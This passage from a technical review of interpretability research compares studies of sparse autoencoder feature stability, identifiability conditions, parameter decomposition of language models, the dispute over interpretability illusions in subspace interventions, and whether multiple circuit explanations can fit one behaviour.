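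*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average similarity to the closest direction, the share of features with similarity above 0.7, and Paulo and Belrose's stricter count. Studies with more than two runs must also decide how many runs a feature has to appear in. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. They call a feature stable if at least 95 per cent of the other runs contain a match, and unstable if at most 5 per cent do. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three autoencoders per setting on Pythia-70m and required a match in both of the other runs.

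| Study and model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | encoder and direction both match in one other run | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia 160M | same | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | direction matches in at least 95% of other runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues, Pythia-70m, k = 64 | direction matches in both other runs | 64% |
| Song and colleagues | average similarity of paired directions | 0.80 |

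Requiring one-to-one pairs makes little difference. Gerasimov and colleagues found almost the same matches when they let several features share a partner, and so did Paulo and Belrose.

The settings of the autoencoder matter much more. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell with larger dictionaries and more active latents, and rose with longer training. Earlier studies that found over 90 per cent of features in common between GPT-2 runs used smaller dictionaries and ReLU autoencoders. In Lim and colleagues' experiments, the stable share fell from 64 per cent at k = 64 to 56 per cent at k = 128 and 3 per cent at k = 256. Most latents at k = 256 were almost never active, but even among the active ones only about 16 per cent were stable.

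Gerasimov and colleagues compared types of autoencoder on the same GPT-2 layer:

| Type | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold per latent) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The penalty made the features much more stable but the reconstruction worse. It may improve stability partly by breaking ties between codes, as in the example of the activation (1, 1). JumpReLU came close to TopK's reconstruction with a third as many unstable features, so stability can improve with little loss in reconstruction.

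Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking on artificial data. The TopK version recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for the ReLU version. Their data had 16 true directions in eight dimensions, with three active at a time, and they gave the TopK autoencoder those numbers. Nobody knows the corresponding numbers for a language model, or whether they exist.

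Longer training reduces the disagreement but doesn't remove it. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the unstable share levelled off at about 8 per cent after ten billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues, like Lim and colleagues, used the same data order for every run, which probably makes the features easier to match than they would be if the order varied.

### Predicting stability from one run

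Training several autoencoders takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict from a single run which features would be stable. They gave a logistic regression six statistics about each feature, such as how often it is active and how much worse the reconstruction is without it. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the regression scored the stable one higher 87 per cent of the time. Scoring by activation frequency alone did so only 61 per cent of the time.

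The best single statistic, at 82 per cent, was crowding, the average cosine similarity between a feature's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features in crowded regions recurred more often, although Lim and colleagues had expected isolated directions to be more stable. A crowded feature might just have more chances to match the wrong neighbour, so the team also compared when the matched features were active. The median correlation was 0.90 for the best match and at most 0.03 for the second-best, which suggests most matches were genuine.

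Measuring stability also reveals a problem that automatic explanations can miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, but some features still received high-scoring explanations.

### When the data determine the dictionary

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the non-convex loss, which has many local optima. But some non-convex losses have only one minimiser, so we also need to know whether the best dictionary is unique. Mathematicians studied this question for sparse codes long before anyone applied sparse coding to language models.

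The spark of a dictionary is the number of directions in its smallest linearly dependent set. If the spark is greater than 2k, each activation has at most one exact code with k or fewer active latents. If an activation had two such codes, z and z′, then z − z′ would have at most 2k nonzero entries and the dictionary would map it to zero. Some set of at most 2k directions would then be linearly dependent, which is impossible when the spark is greater than 2k.

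The three directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) have a spark of 3, since no two are parallel but all three lie in a plane. Codes with one active latent are therefore unique, but codes with two are not, as the activation (1, 1) showed.

This condition can also make the dictionary unique. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem about data that come from a suitable collection of codes, each with at most k active latents. If two dictionaries meet the spark condition and both reproduce these data exactly with k active latents, they differ only in the order and scale of their directions. They argue that TopK training pushes autoencoders towards these conditions. Their argument uses what they call the round-trip property, which means that decoding any code and encoding the result returns the same code. This property implies the spark condition, because if two different codes had the same reconstruction,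 encoding it could not return both.

The theorem is far from applying to language models. Its collection contains k × C(F, k)² codes, which is about 10^363 for a dictionary of 16,384 latents with k = 64. Fewer may be enough, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The theorem also requires exact reconstruction, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK dictionaries leave about 11 per cent of the variance unexplained. Even an autoencoder that reconstructed its training data perfectly would have the round-trip property only for codes its encoder produces.

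Even when the theorem applies, the order of the features remains arbitrary. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) removes this freedom by training the first n features, for every n, to reconstruct the activations as well as they can, so the most widely useful features tend to come first. On artificial data, this raised the average similarity to the true directions from 0.48 to 0.81. On the language model Gemma-2 2B, the order was more consistent between seeds than in a similar design that orders features only in groups, but the average similarity across the whole dictionary was lower. A rule about order, like gauge fixing, cannot determine which features belong in the dictionary.

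### Allowing for reconstruction errors

The spark treats a set of directions as either dependent or independent, but nearly dependent directions also cause trouble if the reconstruction is imperfect. The restricted isometry property measures this. A dictionary D has the property at level δ if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most a given number of active latents. The smaller δ is, the more closely those directions behave like perpendicular ones.

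Two directions of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.9 satisfy the spark condition for k = 1. The codes (1, 0) and (0, 1) differ by (1, −1), whose squared length is 2. The squared distance between their reconstructions is 2 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2, so δ is 0.9. The reconstructions are only 0.45 apart, and an autoencoder with errors of that size could use either latent for the same activation. If the directions were perpendicular, the reconstructions would be 1.41 apart.

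More generally, if two codes, each with at most k active latents, both reconstruct an activation to within ε, their reconstructions are at most 2ε apart. If the property holds at level δ < 1 for codes with 2k active latents, the codes are at most 2ε/√(1 − δ) apart. This is the same problem as with nearly tied weights in a linear model.

### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

Two runs could learn the same dictionary but activate different features on the same input. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that, for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder that uses the full dictionary can be replaced by another that is equally accurate but activates different latents on a non-negligible share of inputs. In the earlier example with three directions, one encoder could represent (1, 1) with the first two features and another with only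 the third.

They therefore measure the overlap of the active latents as well as the similarity of the dictionaries. They also try three changes to the TopK autoencoder:

- Code entries can be negative, so one direction can do the work of two opposite ones.
- A penalty discourages near-dependence among directions. Checking every combination would take too long, so it covers only sets that the encoder's own outputs suggest are likely to interfere.
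- A more flexible encoder refines each code over five steps.

The identifiable sparse autoencoder (iSAE) includes the first two changes, and iSAE-ME includes all three. Nelson and colleagues prove that two runs must learn nearly the same dictionary and codes if their reconstruction error is small, their dictionaries meet a restricted isometry condition on the codes that occur, and the data contain a wide enough variety of codes. The bounds on the differences between runs shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does.

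On artificial data with random directions, iSAE-ME behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts. The average similarity between dictionaries was 0.999, and the overlap of active latents was 0.997. The figures for TopK were 0.606 and 0.113. On activations from Pythia-160M, with 4,096 latents and k = 40, the results were mixed:

| Version | Reconstruction error | Similarity of dictionaries | Overlap of active latents |
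|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Negative entries only | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

With 40 active latents in each run, an overlap of 0.398 means the runs share about 23 latents, and 0.631 means they share about 31. All of the improvement here comes from allowing negative entries, since both measures fell when Nelson and colleagues added the penalty. The version with the lowest reconstruction error had the least overlap, although its matched codes still differed less numerically than those from TopK. Nelson and colleagues suspect that iSAE-ME is limited by how hard it is to train.

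The penalty did make the dictionary better suited to unique codes. When Nelson and colleagues replaced the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard algorithm that builds a code one direction at a time, the penalty raised the overlap from 0.398 to 0.472. The learned encoder did not benefit from this improvement.

### Unstable features in a reproducible subspace

When a feature does not reappear in another run, its direction may still lie in a subspace that every run finds. Suppose one run learns the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another learns (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which are the same pair rotated by 45 degrees. The activation (1, 3) has coefficients 1 and 3 in the first pair, and 2.83 and 1.41 in the second. If coefficients can be negative, either pair can reproduce every activation in the plane. An analyst would interpret the two pairs differently, although they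 span the same plane.

In this example the best cosine similarity is 0.71, which just passes the usual threshold. In three dimensions, every direction can fall below it. The directions (2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3 are perpendicular and span the space, but none has a similarity above 0.67 with any of the three axes.

Sparsity can settle the choice of basis if the activations are concentrated along the directions of one basis. If most activations in the plane lie along (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first run's dictionary represents each of these with one active latent, while the second run's uses two. The ambiguity remains when the activations are not concentrated in this way, or when too many features share a small subspace.

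Gerasimov and colleagues tested the second case with artificial data. They built each 32-dimensional activation by adding eight directions from a set of 100. Of these 100, 80 were generic and 20 lay in a single plane. The generic directions reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so this dictionary has a spark of at most 3. Unique codes with eight active latents would require a spark of at least 17.

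The unstable features of GPT-2 show a weaker form of this pattern. They fill fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the main subspace they span in one run accounts well for the unstable features of other runs. But their effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions they fill, is about 60 per cent of the full dimension, so they are much less confined than 20 features in a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature arises in this way.

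The unstable features also matter less to the model. Stable features are active about two and a half times as often, so the team removed four unstable features for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the stable features still harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction far more. Automatic explanations mentioned substrings for 39 per cent of unstable features but only 11 per cent of stable ones.

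Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several runs, kept those that reappeared most often, and briefly retrained the resulting dictionary. The retrained dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and consisted mostly of stable features. However, this method requires training several autoencoders first.

### Splitting up the weights

A sparse autoencoder describes a network's activations, but not how its weights compute them. Linear parameter decomposition instead splits the weights themselves. If θ is the list of all the network's weights, the method looks for parameter vectors that add up to it,

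θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C,

such that the network needs only a few of them for any given input. One vector might hold the weights that store a single fact, for example, even if those weights are scattered over several layers.

The sum alone says nothing about the network, because for any vector P at all, θ = P + (θ − P). Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, therefore set three requirements:

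- Faithfulness: the parts add up to the original weights.
- Minimality: as few parts as possible are needed to reproduce the output for each input.
- Simplicity: each part uses as few layers and has as low a rank as possible.

Faithfulness ties the explanation to this particular network, since a different set of weights could compute the same function. To see what the other two requirements add, take a layer with two inputs whose weight matrix is the identity, so it copies its input. Suppose only one input is nonzero at a time. We could keep the matrix whole, split it into its two diagonal entries, or split it into the rotated pair

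½ [1 1; 1 1] and ½ [1 −1; −1 1],

where a semicolon separates the rows. All three choices are faithful.

| Parts | Number needed for (x, 0) or (0, x) | Rank of each part |
|---|---|---|
| The whole matrix | 1 | 2 |
| The two diagonal entries | 1 | 1 |
| The rotated pair | 2 | 1 |

Simplicity rules out the whole matrix and minimality rules out the rotated pair, leaving the diagonal entries. But this choice depends on the data. If the inputs were multiples of (1, 1) and (1, −1), the rotated pair would be better. If the inputs varied in all directions, nearly every input would require both parts of either pair, and infinitely many other rotations would work equally well.

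### From attributions to random masks

Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, has a loss for each requirement. The first is the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the parts. For the second, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each part matters for an input, then trains the sum of only the most important parts to reproduce the network's output. The third penalises the singular values of the active parts, which pushes their rank down.

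The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, up to small errors. One network stored more features than it had dimensions, another computed more nonlinear functions than it had neurons, and the third spread each function over several layers. However, every part takes as much memory as the whole network. The analyst also has to guess in advance how many parts the network uses for each input, and the method misses the right parts if that guess is poor.

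Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, address both problems. They split each weight matrix into subcomponents of rank one,

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + …,

where the vector V_c determines which inputs a subcomponent responds to and U_c determines what it outputs. For each input, a small trained network gives every subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, and trains the decomposition so that the output stays the same. A penalty keeps the importances low, so a subcomponent gets a high value only if removing it would change the output.

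Random multipliers expose faulty explanations that would pass a simpler test. Suppose we add a matrix R and its negative −R to the two diagonal entries in the earlier example. The sum is still faithful, and removing R and −R together changes nothing. But if the random multipliers are 0.8 and 0.3, 0.5R remains and changes the output. Both additions would need high importances, so the penalty favours leaving them out.

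In tests by Bushnaq and colleagues, the stochastic method recovered the mechanisms of the same toy networks and of two harder ones on which the attribution-based method had failed. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) extended the stochastic method to attention. They trained a two-layer transformer to find an earlier copy of a special token and predict the token that had followed it. As expected, the decomposition showed that the first layer marks the token that follows the special one and the second layer copies it.

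They also decomposed GPT-2 using only two sentences, about the sports Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play, and found 96 active subcomponents. With so few examples, the decomposition can build new computations in the weights that the model does not use for those examples. Least squares has a similar freedom when there are more predictors than examples. Christensen and Smith reduce the problem by replacing only some layers at a time, so each replacement has to work with the original layers around it.

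### Decomposing a whole language model

Random multipliers may rarely produce the combinations that do the most damage. Suppose 1,000 subcomponents are unneeded for an input, and half of them raise an output by 0.01 while the other half lower it by 0.01. With random multipliers between 0 and 1, these effects mostly cancel, and the output typically changes by about 0.09. Keeping only the subcomponents that raise the output would change it by 5.

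Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore add an adversary to the training, which uses gradients to search for the most damaging multipliers. They decomposed all the matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, except those that convert tokens to and from activations. The decomposition used 9,972 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, with an average of 205 needed for each token. Many had a recognisable role, such as one in the second attention layer that responds to the word "it".

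The decomposition withstands only a limited adversarial search. The divergence between the output probabilities of the decomposed model and the original was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160 steps, where 0 means no difference. This shows that many of the supposedly unneeded subcomponents can still disrupt the output in some combinations, although Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable.

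When the team varied the number of available subcomponents by a factor of eight, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. In contrast, the number of features in transcoders, which imitate feedforward layers using sparse codes, grew roughly in proportion to the space available.

The subcomponents themselves were much less consistent. The team decomposed the model again with another seed and found, for each piece, the most similar piece in the other run:

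| Pieces | Average similarity to the closest match |
|---|---|
| Input directions V | 0.52 |
| Output directions U | 0.48 |
| Whole subcomponents UVᵀ | 0.28 |
| Whole subcomponents before training | 0.01 |
| Transcoder features, trained to match the model's output | 0.44 |
| Transcoder features, trained to match each layer | 0.81 |

The figure for whole subcomponents is lower because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their input and output directions. This figure is still well above the one for untrained subcomponents, so the runs find some common structure. But two decompositions of the same model with the same losses differ in most of their details.

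Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct decomposition, and suggest that a space of them may be equally faithful to the network's mechanisms. The low similarity between runs does not prove this, since one or both may not have reached the best decomposition. Nor does the better score of layer-by-layer transcoders show that they are closer to the truth. They must match every activation in a layer, including parts that do not affect the output, which gives them more constraints to agree on.

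### Decomposing only part of a model

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, decompose only the weights that matter for chosen inputs. They split each matrix into subcomponents and a remainder that holds everything else. On the chosen inputs, an adversary can remove any amount of the remainder, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the output without it. On ordinary text, the remainder stays fully in place, but the penalty on importance still applies, which discourages subcomponents from interfering where they are not needed.

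They applied this to the same four-layer model with two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers usually complete with "np" and "pd". Decompositions from two seeds agreed much more closely than those of the full model, especially in their input directions, but agreement was weaker for the output directions in the query and key matrices. The team also decomposed the model for each prompt separately. Of the 77 subcomponents in the joint decomposition, 69 had a strong match in at least one of the separate ones.

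These checks cover only two seeds and two short prompts, so decompositions of broader behaviour may not agree as well. In a stricter test of whether the subcomponents do what they appear to do, Vigouroux and Sharkey swapped the output directions of two pairs of subcomponents in a 12-layer model, a change the decomposition had not been trained to handle. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions on most other text barely changed.

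Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that their method may miss some mechanisms when a network has several for the same task. In the earlier two-pathway example, where the output is A OR B, a decomposition could give A an importance of 1 and B an importance of 0. The output would stay correct however much of B an adversary removed. The reverse assignment would work equally well. Giving both nodes an importance of 1 would describe the network more completely but double the penalty, so the method tends to report only one, and which one may depend on the random seed.

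## Does it matter if several explanations fit equally well?

Several explanations may be good if their purpose is to help predict and control the network. But when an explanation is supposed to identify the mechanism the network uses, a test is too weak if two incompatible explanations pass it. The disagreement matters most when the explanations make conflicting claims, because some differ only in the terms they use to describe the same thing.

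### Mechanisms or tools

The best argument for the realist view, that an explanation should name the mechanism, is that two explanations can agree on every test so far and still disagree about the next one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, list methods that worked at first and then failed. Edits to a model's stored facts revert when someone rephrases the question, and probes lose accuracy on data from a new source. Knowing the mechanism would help us predict such failures.

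An explanation can be true without being useful. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that every network has at least one true explanation of each output, the complete record of the computation that produced it. This record formally proves that the input gives the output, but it is rarely concise or illuminating. A useful explanation has to leave out some details, and which ones it can leave out depends on its purpose.

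*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the pragmatist argument that no single explanation of a network is correct for all purposes. But once researchers have decided which questions an explanation must answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors, finding the best one is an objective problem. The paper adds that realists need uniqueness too, because they can claim to have found the true algorithm only if the evidence rules out the alternatives.

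Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, argues on practical grounds for using many explanations at once. An explanation that is simpler than the model must be wrong for some inputs, and its errors grow if new data contain more of those inputs. Li therefore has language models write a set of explanations and uses them to make predictions. This predicted outcomes more accurately than existing methods in tasks such as identifying customers who will leave a service. The explanations describe how features relate to outcomes, so the result does not show that several accounts of a network's internal mechanism can all be right.

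### Equivalent or incompatible

Some rival explanations are equivalent, like the two XOR formulas that differ only by swapping 0 and 1 in the intermediate values. Others contradict each other, as when one analyst attributes a behaviour mainly to a network's early layers and another mainly to its late layers.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent. Their algorithm estimates whether two models share an interpretation without first specifying it, and their conditions for equivalence depend on how similar the models' representations are.

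Joshi and colleagues argue that the differences we can ignore between explanations depend on the task. If we only want to detect whether an input contains a concept, we can apply any invertible linear map to the representation, because a linear boundary stays linear. To steer a model towards a concept, we need the right subspace but not particular axes within it. To edit one piece of knowledge, we need the individual components. Two sparse autoencoders that find different directions in the same plane may therefore be equivalent for steering but not for editing.

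### The dispute over subspace interventions

An interchange intervention can replace only part of a layer's activations, such as the part along one direction v of length 1. If the activations are h on the current input and h′ on another input, the intervention changes h to

h + ((h′ − h)·v)v.

If the output then changes as though the input had changed, researchers often conclude that the network uses v to carry the relevant information. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can go wrong. Their example has three hidden neurons with activations (x, 0, x) and the output 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. The first neuron has no effect on the output, the second is always zero and the third carries x. Suppose the current input is 1 and the other input is 5:

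| Direction v | Activations after the intervention | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Both interventions change the output to 5, but the one in the last row does not use the third neuron. Instead, it uses the difference in the first neuron's activation between the two inputs to activate the second neuron, which is never active in normal operation. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because the intervention works through a dormant pathway.

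They found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the task of choosing between two names. They used distributed alignment search, which learns a direction by optimising the intervention's effect. One search covered a feedforward block that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and another covered the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much each intervention reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

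| What they replaced | Feedforward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that later components ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |

Most of the effect in the feedforward block depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself, but that part hardly mattered in the residual stream.

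Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that even the third neuron of the small network fails the test in the middle row. Removing the ignored part of its direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), for which they calculate an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But the formula requires a vector of length 1, and this one has a length of only 0.45. Rescaling it brings the output back to 5. Rescaling does the same for the supposedly illusory direction, so the test cannot distinguish the two in this network.

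Wu and colleagues' geometric argument is stronger. If we rotate the first two hidden coordinates by 45 degrees, the network computes x − x + x. The illusory direction is now a coordinate that carries x, and another coordinate cancels that x. They see this as a case where one network has several correct abstractions.

Makelov and colleagues accept this for the small network and admit they have no definition of a true mechanistic explanation. For GPT-2, they argue that cancelling signals are less plausible than a block that has no role. Their reasoning implies that such a direction should exist in almost any feedforward block between two components that communicate through the residual stream. They found one with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

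The two sides also disagree about how to measure success. The intervention on the feedforward block changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. They note that lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50 per cent without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often contribute to one signal, so a partial effect can matter. Both teams found the residual stream a much better place to intervene.

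Later work separates harmful side effects of interventions from harmless ones. Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, warn that unnatural activations can trigger computations that never occur otherwise. In the small network, neither (1, 0, 5) nor (3, 2, 1) can occur naturally, because the first and third neurons always match. The mismatch in (1, 0, 5) is harmless because the output ignores the first neuron, but in (3, 2, 1) the unnatural value of the second neuron produces the result. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that this distinction is hard to draw in real networks, where we do not know which interventions succeed for the right reason.

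Either direction will do for someone who only wants to control the small network's output. But if we delete the second neuron, the network still works normally and the intervention on the third neuron still succeeds, while the other has no effect. So a pragmatist can also have reason to prefer one explanation, if they want to predict what happens after such a change.

The mechanism may not matter when the goal is to edit a model's knowledge. Makelov and colleagues show that a small change to a feedforward block's weights can make a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", even if the block does not store the fact. They consider it acceptable for such an edit to work through a dormant pathway. However, a successful edit does not show that the fact was stored in that block.

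### When people need one account

Some uses require explanations to agree. Li gives the example of American lenders, who must tell rejected applicants the specific reasons for the decision. If one analyst blames an applicant's debts and another blames late payments, the applicant does not know what to correct or challenge.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) similarly argues that an audit is worth paying for only if two auditors would reach the same conclusion. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic, and gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations". Uniqueness is then a practical requirement for the statement in the documentation, but two circuits can differ in detail if they support the same statement.

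### One behaviour, 15,840 analyses

Mahale tested whether circuits meet this requirement, using GPT-2 small and the name task. He varied seven choices that an analyst has to make, took every option from a published implementation, and fixed the plan in advance. One of the seven search objectives crashed in the software library, which left 15,840 combinations. No circuit met the required threshold in 8,279 of these, leaving 7,561.

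A fixed program described each circuit by where most of it lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is (sparse, moderate or distributed). Two randomly chosen analyses had different descriptions 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common description, "early layers, distributed", accounted for 41.1 per cent of analyses, and "late layers, sparse" for 28.5 per cent.

The next table shows how often statements would still differ if all analysts agreed on one of the seven choices:

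| Choice | Options | Statements that still differ |
|---|---|---|
| How to score a circuit | 4 | 59.4% |
| How to overwrite the rest of the model | 7 | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 6 | 70.2% |
| Threshold that sets the circuit's size | 3 | 70.7% |
| Altered prompts that supply replacement values | 4 | 70.9% |
| Version of the prompts | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

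No single standard would solve the problem, and repeating the analysis with new seeds would reveal almost none of it.

The circuits themselves had little in common. The median pair shared 4 per cent of the edges that appeared in either circuit, still far more than the roughly 0.3 per cent that two random circuits of the median size (200 edges) would share.

Makou and colleagues found that different circuits for a copying task were largely interchangeable, so Mahale also compared what his circuits do. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3 per cent of examples. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.015, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. He concludes that the circuits are not versions of one mechanism.

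The data do not fully support this conclusion. A third of the circuits had only ten edges, and the smallest circuits were about 51 per cent accurate, close to guessing between two names. These circuits explain poorly how the model performs the task, so their disagreement does not show that good explanations conflict. The largest circuits were about 95 per cent accurate and agreed on about 92 per cent of examples. Two circuits with that accuracy and unrelated errors would agree on 90.5 per cent, so a low kappa here mainly means that the circuits make different mistakes. The results are therefore compatible with those of Makou and colleagues, who kept the search method fixed and varied the tokens.

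Differences in circuit size also explain much of the 73.2 per cent. Among circuits of the same size, statements differed 27.5 per cent of the time, compared with 42.3 per cent for random circuits. Even a statement that names only the layers changes for 27.1 per cent of pairs of equal size. An auditor could not rely on such a statement either, although the study covers only one model and one task.

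Mahale proposes that anyone who files such a statement should list the defensible analyses and report how many support it. The statement would pass if the share were high enough, for example 80, 90 or 95 per cent. Because the rule measures only agreement, a statement can pass without being true. Random circuits with at least 1,000 edges, for instance, touch every part of the model, so they all produce the same statement, and their statement would pass. The result also depends on who decides which analyses are defensible.

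### Stricter tests and random networks

One remedy is to hold each explanation to a stricter standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes two common requirements for a circuit. The circuit is necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour when run alone. Redundant pathways make it hard to meet both requirements. In the earlier two-pathway example, only the two pathways together satisfy both.

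How to make the test stricter depends on why the explanations disagree. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more varied interventions when a network has several sufficient mechanisms, and a narrower class of explanations when many predictive models fit the same data. Adding tests can only narrow the set of explanations that fit exactly, and more than one may remain.

Another remedy is to run the same analysis on an untrained network. In a 2009 study, standard methods found apparent responses to social situations in brain scans of a dead salmon. Similarly, a simple classifier could predict the sentiment of film reviews with some accuracy from the activations of a language model with random weights. Finding such a signal in a trained model is therefore weak evidence that training produced it.

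Researchers can randomise all the weights, reset only one block, or rotate the activations at one layer. Each comparison tests a different alternative explanation, and none requires retraining. With 20 random versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. These comparisons can show that a finding would appear without any learned mechanism, but they cannot distinguish between two explanations that both depend on what the network learned.

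### Stable circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee that small changes to the examples used for discovery will not change a circuit. Their method works with any search algorithm:

1. Delete each example at random with a fixed probability, and run the search on what remains.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times, and count how often each component appears.
3. Include components that appear nearly every time, exclude those that almost never appear, and leave the rest undecided.

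The final circuit contains only the included components. In the main image experiments, the deletion probability was 0.6 and a component needed more than 95 per cent of the votes. With 99.9 per cent confidence, its status then stays the same if someone adds, removes or replaces any one example. Other settings cover up to 59 such changes. Reusing calculations keeps the running time to about 2.4 times that of a single search.

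On the name task, the certified circuit for GPT-2 used 58 per cent fewer edges than an ordinary one and was just as accurate. For image classifiers, certified circuits were more accurate, but the measure tests each circuit only on pictures of its own class. A crocodile circuit that always answered "crocodile" would get a perfect score. On one set of difficult images, certified circuits scored 94 per cent and the full model 7 per cent. The circuits may have isolated useful features, but they did not reproduce the model's behaviour.

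The guarantee covers changes to the examples, but not to the search method, the scoring or the way of overwriting the rest of the model. It also doesn't ensure that the explanation is unique. In the two-pathway example, if the search always started with A, the method would certify B and exclude A only because of the search order.

Makou and colleagues suggest the simpler approach of repeating the search and keeping only the edges that appear in most runs. This removes much of the noise, but it can hide redundancy. If each search kept pathway A or B at random, each pathway would appear in about half the runs, and a stricter cut-off would remove both. The remaining circuit would be unable to do the task, so researchers need to test the circuit again after combining the runs.

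### Reporting the whole set

When the evidence fits several explanations, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them, with a measure of uncertainty. Analysts of linear models already do this with sets of near-optimal models, and some report only the conclusions that hold for every model in the set. For the two pathways, a test without interventions would support "A or B is sufficient" but would not show which one the network needs.

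Explanations that fit equally well may have too little in common for the shared content to be useful. In Mahale's study, 47.9 per cent of the statements named early layers, 43.6 per cent late layers and 8.5 per cent middle layers, so the full set doesn't support any conclusion about which layers matter most. Researchers could justifiably narrow the set by requiring circuits to perform the task accurately, but not by choosing a scoring method only because it gives consistent answers.

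### Matching claims to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should decide what they want to claim before they ask whether an explanation is unique. They distinguish three kinds of evidence, illustrated here with a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Finding | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Some activations predict refusal | We can read refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
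| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here affects refusal in the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism |
| A certain change would have made the model refuse one particular prompt | The change would have worked in that case | It would work for other prompts |

They classify necessity for a particular input as a claim of the last kind, and say such claims are hard to verify. But with a neural network, we can often remove a component and rerun the same prompt. The hard part is deciding what should replace the component's activations and what else to hold fixed. Showing that a circuit is unique takes further evidence.

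In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. The result depends partly on how readers interpret words such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely. They attribute the gap to unsettled terminology rather than to unreliable findings.

They also argue that success on practical test tasks supports a broader conclusion only if the tests rule out mechanisms that would pass them but fail at the real goal. A steering method that works on a set of test prompts may be good enough for those prompts, but its success does not show that it will work on new attempts to bypass the model's safeguards.

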